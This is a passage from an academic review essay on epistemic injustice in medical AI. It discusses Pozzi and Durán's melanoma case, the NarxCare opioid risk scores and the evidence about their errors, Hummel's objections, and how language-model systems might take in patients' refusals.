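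The lack of an alternative is a better reply, because the right to refuse a treatment doesn't include a right to receive a different one. However, a country doctor with no computer may also be unable to think of another treatment, and he doesn't objectify his patient if he listens to her and refers her to a specialist. The reply supports the practical case for systems that can respond to patients' values, but it establishes a wrong to the patient as a knower only if the hospital has made the system her only route to an alternative.

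In their 2026 work, Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma consider a doctor who can still make the decision. They examine three proposals for what she should do when her judgment differs from a system's recommendation: defer to the system, overrule it, or ask another clinician for a second opinion. As an example of deference, they cite Bjerring and Busch, who hold that a doctor who meets her obligations as a knower will align her verdict with a superior system's, even though this threatens patient-centred medicine. Pozzi and colleagues object to giving a system that kind of authority. They use Arnon Keren's definition, on which an authority's statement gives other people a reason to disregard their other evidence. If med+ML had such authority, the doctor would have a reason to disregard other evidence about the best treatment, including what the patient tells her. This explains more clearly than the 2024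 article how a recommendation could silence a patient.

They are also wary of a general rule in favour of overruling. The World Health Organization and the American Medical Association want people to be able to override medical systems, and the EU's AI Act provides for a power to "disregard, override or reverse the output". Pozzi and colleagues object that such provisions don't specify when to use this power, so a doctor who distrusts algorithms might reject good advice. Their example of a harmful override is the Smiler rollercoaster at Alton Towers, a theme park in England, where a person overruled a computerised safety system and five people were seriously injured. A second opinion may not help either, because a patient with a clot in the lung may not have time to wait for one, and the second doctor may propose yet another treatment.

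They recommend no standard procedure for disagreements. A disagreement can come from different evidence, different weightings of the same evidence or different values, and each calls for a different response. But they accept in a footnote that overriding a system can be well justified when its output is incompatible with the values of the people it affects. This applies to the melanoma patient, and in accepting it they largely concede the objection that the 2024 article resisted. A doctor who can override the system should do so in this case.

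The melanoma case also shows a limit of this approach. The doctor and med+ML agree about chemotherapy and the patient disagrees, so a rule for disagreements between clinician and system would not apply. Pozzi and colleagues do warn that agreement can mislead, because clinician and system may both be wrong while seeming to confirm each other. In *Embracing Human-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, based on an Oxford roundtable of May 2025, Pozzi and Jongsma ask whether doctors should tell patients about a disagreement and how patients' preferences should then count, but they leave both questions open.

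### A theory, a device or a hospital's rules

Pozzi and Durán shift between three possible sources of the wrong to the patient. They write that the informativeness account, a theory, holds the assessment of med+ML fixed; that med+ML, a device, cannot take in the patient's refusal; and that the doctor does not intervene, which concerns how a hospital works. It matters which of these causes the harm, because a theory in a philosophy journal cannot by itself stop a patient from being heard.

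The hospital's rules matter most, except where the doctor cannot find an alternative without a better device. We can see this by changing one thing at a time. Suppose everyone in the hospital reads the 2024 article and agrees with it, but the device and the rules stay the same. Med+ML still recommends chemotherapy, the doctor still may not depart from that recommendation, and the patient is no better off. Now suppose the hospital buys a system that accepts information about values, but forbids staff to reopen a recommendation. If the patient refuses after the first output, her refusal still changes nothing. Her refusal does count if the hospital keeps its rigid system and its old theory, but requires doctors to ask patients about their values and lets patients choose another treatment.

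The informativeness account may still have an indirect influence. Designers and hospital managers who think a system has been fully assessed once it passes its tests have little reason to provide a way to reopen the assessment. This is probably the most charitable reading of the article, but it implies that the account could lead to bad systems, not that the account itself objectifies the patient.

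Pozzi and Santoni de Sio now place the problem in the whole arrangement around a system, including its data and interfaces, the rules and laws that govern it, and the managers who decide whether and how doctors must use it. They call for meaningful human control, which requires this arrangement to respond to the relevant reasons of the people involved. A patient's reason for refusing blood has no effect if no one with power over the treatment takes it into account, so they regard epistemic justice as a condition of control. They also warn that inviting patients to participate is not enough and may even lead to exploitation if nobody acts on what they say. Elsewhere Pozzi agrees with Hull that critics of unfair algorithms often focus on the technology and neglect the social conditions in which it operates.

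### Social causes that systems leave out

In a companion chapter, *Social Causes and Epistemic (in)Justice in Medical Machine Learning-Mediated Medical Practices*, Pozzi and Durán (2024) turn to facts about patients' lives. Social inequality and low socio-economic status help cause some illnesses, and medical systems can conceal these causes. They argue that this concealment reinforces unjust distributions and can also lead to epistemic injustice.

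Imagine a woman whose asthma gets worse because her flat is full of mould. A program that has only her test results and prescriptions recommends a stronger inhaler. She knows that she breathes more easily when she stays with her sister, but the program cannot take this into account. Her case is in one respect stronger than the melanoma patient's, because the mould, unlike a refusal of blood, is part of the medical explanation. The program's account of her illness is therefore incomplete on purely medical grounds. The link with injustice is also easier to see, since poor people are more likely to live in such flats. But recording housing conditions would solve much of the problem without any change in the relation between ethics and epistemology.

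### Measuring objectification

Quaresmini, Piccinin and Breschi (2026), in *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making*, try to put a number on such wrongs. They represent each form of epistemic injustice as a deficit, the gap between an ideal condition and the actual one. For epistemic objectification the deficit is

|*a*<sub>s</sub> − *a*<sub>h←s</sub>|

where *a*<sub>s</sub> is the speaker's epistemic agency and *a*<sub>h←s</sub> is the agency that the hearer recognises in her. They then use indices from economics to measure how unevenly a good such as credibility or attention is spread across people.

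They test these indices on a simulated online platform, not in a hospital, and they do not simulate objectification. The platform has 100 users in two equal groups. Repeatedly boosting one group's influence raised overall inequality of attention less than boosting a random half of the users did, but it increased the separation between the groups much more, so a single index would have missed one of these effects.

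In medicine, the indices could miss the problem altogether. Suppose a hospital gives every patient's word a weight of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each patient has a deficit of 0.9, but the Gini index of inequality is 0 (perfect equality) because the hospital discounts everyone's word equally. Or suppose that 98 patients out of 100 receive a recommendation that fits their values (scored 1) and two do not (scored 0). The Gini index is only 0.02. The Atkinson index, which has a setting for how much the worst-off matter, is also 0.02 at a setting of 0.5, but reaches its maximum of 1 at a setting of 1. How much the two patients affect the index therefore depends on a moral choice about the setting.

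The measure does not settle the question about prejudice either. Quaresmini and colleagues say that deficits amount to epistemic injustice when they are systematic and structured by identity-based prejudices. By that definition, the melanoma patient has a deficit but may not suffer an injustice. Quaresmini and colleagues also concede that their formula does not capture everything that makes such treatment wrong, and that a badly chosen proxy could hide the harm. For instance, a hospital could count how often a patient's refusal leads to a different recommendation, but a high count would not show whether anyone had asked the patients or a program had guessed their wishes.

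## Opioid risk scores and the evidence that patients are wronged

The melanoma patient is imaginary, so her case can't show how often real patients are in her position. Pozzi and Durán also give a real example, the opioid risk scores that American doctors and pharmacists see when deciding whether to supply a painkiller. Pozzi has returned to these scores in several later works, and they are the main evidence for the claim that a medical program can deprive patients of a say.

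### What NarxCare does

American states run prescription drug monitoring programs, databases of the opioids and other controlled drugs that each patient has received. NarxCare, made by Bamboo Health (formerly Appriss), analyses these records and gives each patient separate scores for narcotics, sedatives and stimulants, as well as an Overdose Risk Score. According to Marketplace's *Artificial intelligence may influence whether you can get pain medication* (2023), the overdose score uses factors such as dosage and the number of doctors and pharmacies involved, but Bamboo Health did not disclose the formula. In *Paths Forward for Clinicians Amidst the Rise of Unregulated Clinical Decision Support*, Buonora, Axson and colleagues (2023) report that doctors in more than 45 states see the scores in patients' electronic records, for example beside height, weight and allergies.

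In *Dosing Discrimination*, the legal scholar Jennifer Oliva (2022) objects to what NarxCare treats as signs of risk: the number of prescribers, the method of payment, the distance a patient travels, and any history of crime or sexual trauma. A poor rural patient may pay cash because she has no insurance and drive two hours because no clinic is closer. Women report sexual trauma more often than men, and members of racial minorities are more likely to have criminal records, so these signs would raise their scores in particular.

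It is uncertain whether NarxCare uses all of this. Oliva writes that Bamboo Health concedes that it gathers court records and trauma histories. Buonora and colleagues found that the company's promotional materials mention only data from the monitoring databases, but that several states put criminal histories into those databases and that, according to user manuals from as late as May 2020, the platform would take in other sources. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio state as fact that sexual assault and criminal records are used in the score, which is more definite than the public evidence supports.

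Bamboo Health tells doctors not to base decisions on the scores alone. But as Oliva explains, most states require doctors to check the monitoring data before they prescribe, and the federal Drug Enforcement Administration searches the same data for doctors who prescribe too much. Those doctors may face a criminal investigation or lose their licence to prescribe controlled drugs. The laws Oliva describes don't require doctors to turn away patients with high scores, but doctors risk little by doing so and could lose their careers by prescribing.

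The pressure varies a good deal. Minnesota requires most opioid prescribers to search its database before prescribing, but has limited power to enforce the rule. In 2023 four in ten of them did not search it, according to *Prescription drug monitoring program use by opioid prescribers*, and these clinicians accounted for 32% of the opioid prescriptions that patients filled. Among the tenth who prescribed most, only 8% never searched. People with chronic pain presumably depend most on these heavy prescribers.

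### How strong is the evidence?

The best-known case is that of Kathryn, who has severe abdominal pain from endometriosis. In July 2020 a hospital gave her opioids, then stopped them and discharged her while she was still unwell, telling her that her chart contained high risk scores. Her gynaecologist then stopped treating her. The journalist Maia Szalavitz, who reported the story, later wrote in an essay reproduced by the AI Incident Database that the score "seems to have been elevated" by prescriptions for Kathryn's two sick dogs, which were on file under her name. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio omit the "seems" and present this as fact, but Szalavitz's caution is appropriate because the formula is secret.

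Even in the cautious version, the case shows why a patient's word matters. Kathryn could have explained in one sentence that some of the prescriptions were for her dogs, and anyone could have checked with the vet. Unlike the melanoma patient's refusal of blood, what she knew bore on whether the program's information was accurate.

Pozzi and Santoni de Sio also rely on interviews that Gillian Leichtling and colleagues published in 2017. When a new patient's profile was worrying, the doctors "reported declining to prescribe, except in the case of acute, verifiable" conditions. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio describe these doctors as users of automated risk scores, but the quoted sentence mentions only monitoring profiles, and when Pozzi quoted it in 2023 she described the doctors as users of monitoring programs. A typical report of the time listed the patient's drugs, prescribers and pharmacies,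 according to *Use of Pharmacotherapies in the Treatment of Alcohol Use Disorders* (2015), which mentions no score. The interviews are therefore good evidence that doctors may deny a patient treatment because of a suspicious record, but they only weakly support the claim that an algorithm makes this worse.

There is a similar problem with a figure that Pozzi and Santoni de Sio use to show that NarxCare wrongly flags people with complex illnesses. Citing Buonora and colleagues, they report that 20% of the patients flagged for "doctor and pharmacy shopping" had cancer. The figure comes from a study that applied a common definition of such shopping to prescription data, and Buonora and colleagues say only that NarxCare *likely* uses this factor. The figure shows that one probable ingredient of the score is a poor sign of misuse in people who need many specialists, but it doesn't give NarxCare's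 own error rate.

A 2021 validation study by Gerald Cochran and colleagues used one year of data from Ohio and Indiana to compare the NarxCare score with a World Health Organization questionnaire on substance use. As Buonora and colleagues report, it found a false positive rate of 17% and a false negative rate of 13%. Agreement between the two measures was 0.35, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Patients with worse pain and those who were disabled, retired or widowed were the most likely to get scores that were too high. Bamboo Health's *Peer-Reviewed Study Validates NarxCare as Effective Patient Screening Solution for Opioid Risk* presents a peer-reviewed study as proof that the product works. Buonora and colleagues reply that the questionnaire does not measure overdoses, and that as of late 2023 nobody had published a study relating the scores to such clinical outcomes.

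The questionnaire also relies on what patients say about themselves. Doctors may use a high score as a reason to doubt a patient's word, yet the study that supports the score treated patients' word as reliable enough to test the score against. The two are consistent, since people have less reason to lie to a researcher than to a doctor who controls their prescription.

Buonora and colleagues wrote in November 2023 that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not approved NarxCare, although the agency's 2022 guidance seemed to classify the software as a medical device. Earlier that year, the Center for U.S. Policy had petitioned the FDA to declare NarxCare a misbranded device and take it off the market, as Axios' *FDA weighs when software becomes a medical device* (2023) reported. The FDA rejected the petition that July as outside the scope of its petition process, according to Anson's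 *Petition Asks FDA to Take NarxCare Off the Market*, so it did not rule on whether the scores are safe or accurate.

NarxCare is therefore an awkward example for the 2024 article. Pozzi and Durán stipulated that med+ML is reliable and provides good explanations, but NarxCare doesn't recommend treatments, and its maker keeps the formula secret. On Durán's own account of reliability, a doctor has little reason to believe a score that outsiders have barely tested. Its use can be condemned on ordinary epistemological grounds, so the informativeness account is adequate for this case. NarxCare better supports another premise of the article, that laws and institutions can leave a doctor unable to depart from a program's output.

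### Disbelieved or disregarded

Pozzi's two 2023 articles argue that the scores cause both of Fricker's kinds of epistemic injustice. *Testimonial injustice in medical machine learning* (Pozzi 2023) starts from the "markers of trustworthiness" that people use to decide whom to believe, such as Fricker's example of being a gentleman in seventeenth-century England. A doctor who can see a broken bone on an X-ray hardly needs such a marker, but chronic pain often leaves nothing to see, so the doctor looks for a sign that the patient is honest. Pozzi argues that the risk score has become that sign, and that it is a bad one because it applies a correlation found in a population to an individual patient without considering the patient's circumstances. Unlike one doctor's prejudice, which a colleague can correct, a wrong score still affects the patient at the next clinic.

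Pozzi accepts that doctors may disbelieve patients for good reasons. The complaint that a score judges an individual by data about a population would also count against doctors' own judgment, because their experience comes from other patients too. The stronger complaint is that the score is hard to contest. If a doctor suspects misuse because a patient has seen five specialists, the patient can explain why she needed five, but if the doctor sees only a high score, neither of them knows what the patient should explain.

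In *Automated opioid risk scores*, Pozzi (2023) argues that NarxCare causes hermeneutical injustice. She says it has an "unwarranted epistemic privilege" because it in effect sets what counts as a high risk of addiction, and nobody in the consulting room can correct it. This hinders understanding between doctor and patient, and the burden falls mostly on groups that already have little say. Pozzi calls the process "automated hermeneutical appropriation". Here she cites her article with Durán, then under review, for the claim that users cannot feed information back into such a system.

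This argument is less convincing. A score can wrongly flag a patient without changing what "addiction" means, just as a smoke alarm set off by burnt toast does not change what "fire" means. Kathryn had the concept of addiction and knew that it did not apply to her, but she lacked information about her score and a way to correct it. Pozzi's claim would fit better if doctors came to use "high risk" to mean only "has a high score" and stopped asking whether the patient was likely to come to harm. She points out that the platform counts as efficient when prescriptions fall, whatever happens to the patients, which suggests how that might happen.

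The appeal to legal pressure is also in tension with the claim about credibility. A doctor who fears an investigation may refuse to prescribe even if she believes everything Kathryn says. Kathryn would then suffer no testimonial injustice, but her word would make no difference, which is close to what Pozzi and Durán say about the melanoma patient. Some doctors clearly do disbelieve their patients. In interviews by Christi Hildebran and colleagues that Pozzi quotes, one doctor describes leaving the room to look up the patient's record and then confronting anyone who seems to be lying. But fear and disbelief call for different remedies, and training doctors to listen would do little for a patient whose doctor believes her but is afraid of losing a medical licence.

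### Three ways to lose control

Pozzi and Santoni de Sio connect these cases with meaningful human control, drawing on an account that Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven published in 2018. Its tracking condition requires the arrangement around a system to respond to people's relevant reasons. Its tracing condition requires at least one person involved to understand what the system can do and recognise her own moral responsibility for it. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio discuss only tracking, and they describe three "constraints" that stop patients' reasons from reaching the system.

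The objectification constraint applies when staff use a score in place of what the patient could tell them, as the hospital apparently did with Kathryn. Under the capacity constraint, a patient whom doctors repeatedly dismiss may lose confidence in what she knows and become less able to express it. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio compare this with Iris Marion Young's essay "Throwing Like a Girl", which attributes the way girls throw to social expectations they have absorbed rather than biology. Under the self-silencing constraint, the patient could speak but decides not to. Kristie Dotson calls this testimonial smothering, in which a speaker cuts her testimony down to what she thinks her audience can take in. For instance, a man whose pain keeps him from lifting his daughter might report only "seven out of ten" because he expects the doctor to write down nothing else.

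If any of these things happens, a relevant reason goes missing and the tracking condition fails. That reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but it doesn't show how often these things happen. Kathryn's story illustrates the first constraint, but for the other two Pozzi and Santoni de Sio mostly say that such reactions are easy to imagine. The interviews they cite show doctors closing off conversations. They don't show whether patients lose the ability or the will to speak, which someone would have to interview patients to find out.

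Pozzi and Santoni de Sio argue that doctors are wronged too, because their expertise also counts for less when they dare not act on it. Pozzi had argued for this in 2023 using a condition from the philosopher Morten Fibieger Byskov, that a person suffers unjust discrimination as a knower only if she is affected by the decisions she cannot influence. A doctor meets this condition if she has to answer for a prescription but cannot safely follow her own judgement. The 2026 article adds Michael Walzer's idea that each sphere of life has its own standards of justice. Managers who judge pain treatment by its cost-efficiency bring a business standard into medicine.

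It seems unfair to hold a doctor responsible for a decision she can't freely make, but it is less obvious that this wrongs her *as a knower*. A speed limit also prevents an expert driver from using her skill, without casting doubt on what she knows. Byskov's condition is only one of several he considers necessary, so meeting it does not establish an injustice. The doctor's loss of freedom matters most because of its effect on the patient, who has no one else in the room to act on what she says.

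### Hummel's demand for evidence

In *Privilege Under Review*, Hummel (2026) argues that critics of medical AI are too quick to allege epistemic injustice. Fricker's account requires prejudice, so critics who rely on it must show that prejudice was at work. Hummel says that critics who rely on structural accounts that replace prejudice with another feature must likewise show that this feature is present. Researchers have documented automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a program's output, but a doctor who does this need not be prejudiced against the patient. The objection applies directly to Pozzi and Santoni de Sio because they expect automation bias to spread objectification.

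Hummel adds that doubting someone can be a correct response to evidence. Byskov holds that people must have relevant knowledge to be victims of an epistemic injustice, and notes that airline passengers have a great interest in a safe flight but most don't know how to fly the plane. If a program predicted addiction much better than patients and doctors do, ignoring their opinions on that question might not be an injustice.

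How much suspicion a NarxCare flag justifies depends on how common opioid misuse is among a clinic's patients. Suppose the score's published error rates have their usual meaning, with false positives counted as a share of patients who do not misuse drugs and false negatives as a share of those who do. If 100 of a clinic's 1,000 patients misused opioids, the score would correctly flag 87 patients and wrongly flag 153, so almost two in three flagged patients would not be misusing opioids. A doctor who took the flag as proof of lying would give most of them less credibility than they deserve. If 400 of the 1,000 misused opioids, the score would correctly flag 348 and wrongly flag 102, and some suspicion would be reasonable. More than one in five flagged patients would still be telling the truth, which is a good reason to ask before refusing a prescription.

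Hummel concludes that NarxCare does involve epistemic injustice, because its errors are serious, its use is mandatory in practice, and it misses relevant things that patients and doctors know. But he doesn't show that anyone was prejudiced, and relevant knowledge is only one of the conditions he set, so his conclusion doesn't meet his own standard. The fault is probably that the standard is too strict, not that the conclusion is too generous. Nobody could justify to Kathryn a rule that lets a barely tested score outweigh her word, whether or not anyone at the hospital was prejudiced against people like her.

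His other argument is that epistemic justice is one value among several. Doctors also have to prevent harm, which might matter more in a given case, so he denies that meaningful human control always requires epistemic justice. This could be right for opioids if the scores saved many lives, but there isn't yet evidence that they do. *Opioid deprescribing*, a 2025 review, finds that monitoring programs can reduce harmful events, but research has also linked them to more heroin overdoses and to undertreated pain. Those findings are about the programs' databases, and the benefit of adding a score is still unknown. Pain News Network's *Researchers Say Opioid Risk Tool Has ‘Too Many False Alarms’* reports that a comparable score from the records company Epic flagged only 185 of 2,362 patients who went on to have an overdose or a diagnosis of opioid use disorder.

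Hummel does not discuss the 2024 article, but the requirement that there be prejudice, or some structural substitute for it, plainly applies, since Pozzi and Durán say that nobody in the melanoma case is prejudiced. The point about accuracy is a much weaker objection to the article. However accurately med+ML assesses a tumour, the patient is the better authority on whether she will accept blood. She is like an airline passenger telling the pilot where she wants to go rather than how to fly.

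A hospital also can't easily say that better care outweighs the patient's exclusion, because what counts as better care depends partly on what she values. Hummel himself distinguishes solving a medical problem from constructing it, which includes choosing which outcomes to aim for, and he asks whether people can still revise those choices once a program is in use. Pozzi and Durán's "loop back" is a demand that people be able to revise them. The practical core of their argument therefore survives Hummel's challenge, but they would need to show that real systems prevent such revision.

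### When the output is no longer fixed

Patients cannot change the output of NarxCare or med+ML by speaking. Systems built on large language models accept ordinary sentences, so a patient or doctor can type "no transfusions" and ask again. The premise that the system cannot take in the refusal does not hold for these systems, and the loop that Pozzi and Durán describe need not start.

A model that takes in a patient's statement may still give it the wrong weight. It might acknowledge a refusal of chemotherapy and recommend chemotherapy anyway, or reject the best treatment because the patient said she disliked needles. A fair test would give a model the same case with and without the refusal. The probability of melanoma should stay the same, while the comparison of treatments and the reasons given for it should change. A third version, with a mild preference in place of the refusal, would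 show whether the model distinguishes between the two.

In *Dimensions of Algorithmic Injustice in Medicine and Healthcare*, Pozzi (2025) warns that mental health chatbots may fail people whose experiences differ from those of the dominant groups that the systems reflect. She also sees how a generative model might help a patient find words for symptoms she struggles to describe, provided that the doctor does not then trust the model's version over the patient's. Pozzi suggests that doctors reach their own conclusions in parallel with a system instead of only monitoring it. This would help Kathryn only if her doctor were also free to act on that independent conclusion.

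A system can displace a doctor to different degrees. Styger, de Heer Kloots and colleagues (2026) make this point about scientists in *Why Are Human Epistemic Agents Not Displaced in Machine Learning Scientific Inquiries?*, a chapter in a volume edited by Durán and Pozzi. They say that displacement depends on which tasks people hand over and how much of each. They do not discuss doctors, but the same idea applies. Their reassurance that people remain involved in designing and interpreting models, however, would be little comfort to a patient who never meets those people. NarxCare takes over much of the work of estimating risk and formally leaves the prescription to the doctor, while med+ML, as Pozzi and Durán imagine it, takes over the diagnosis, the choice of treatment and the explanation. A doctor could hand over all of the diagnosis and much of the explanation and still keep the one task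 the melanoma patient needs from her, which is to ask the patient what she will accept and act on the answer.
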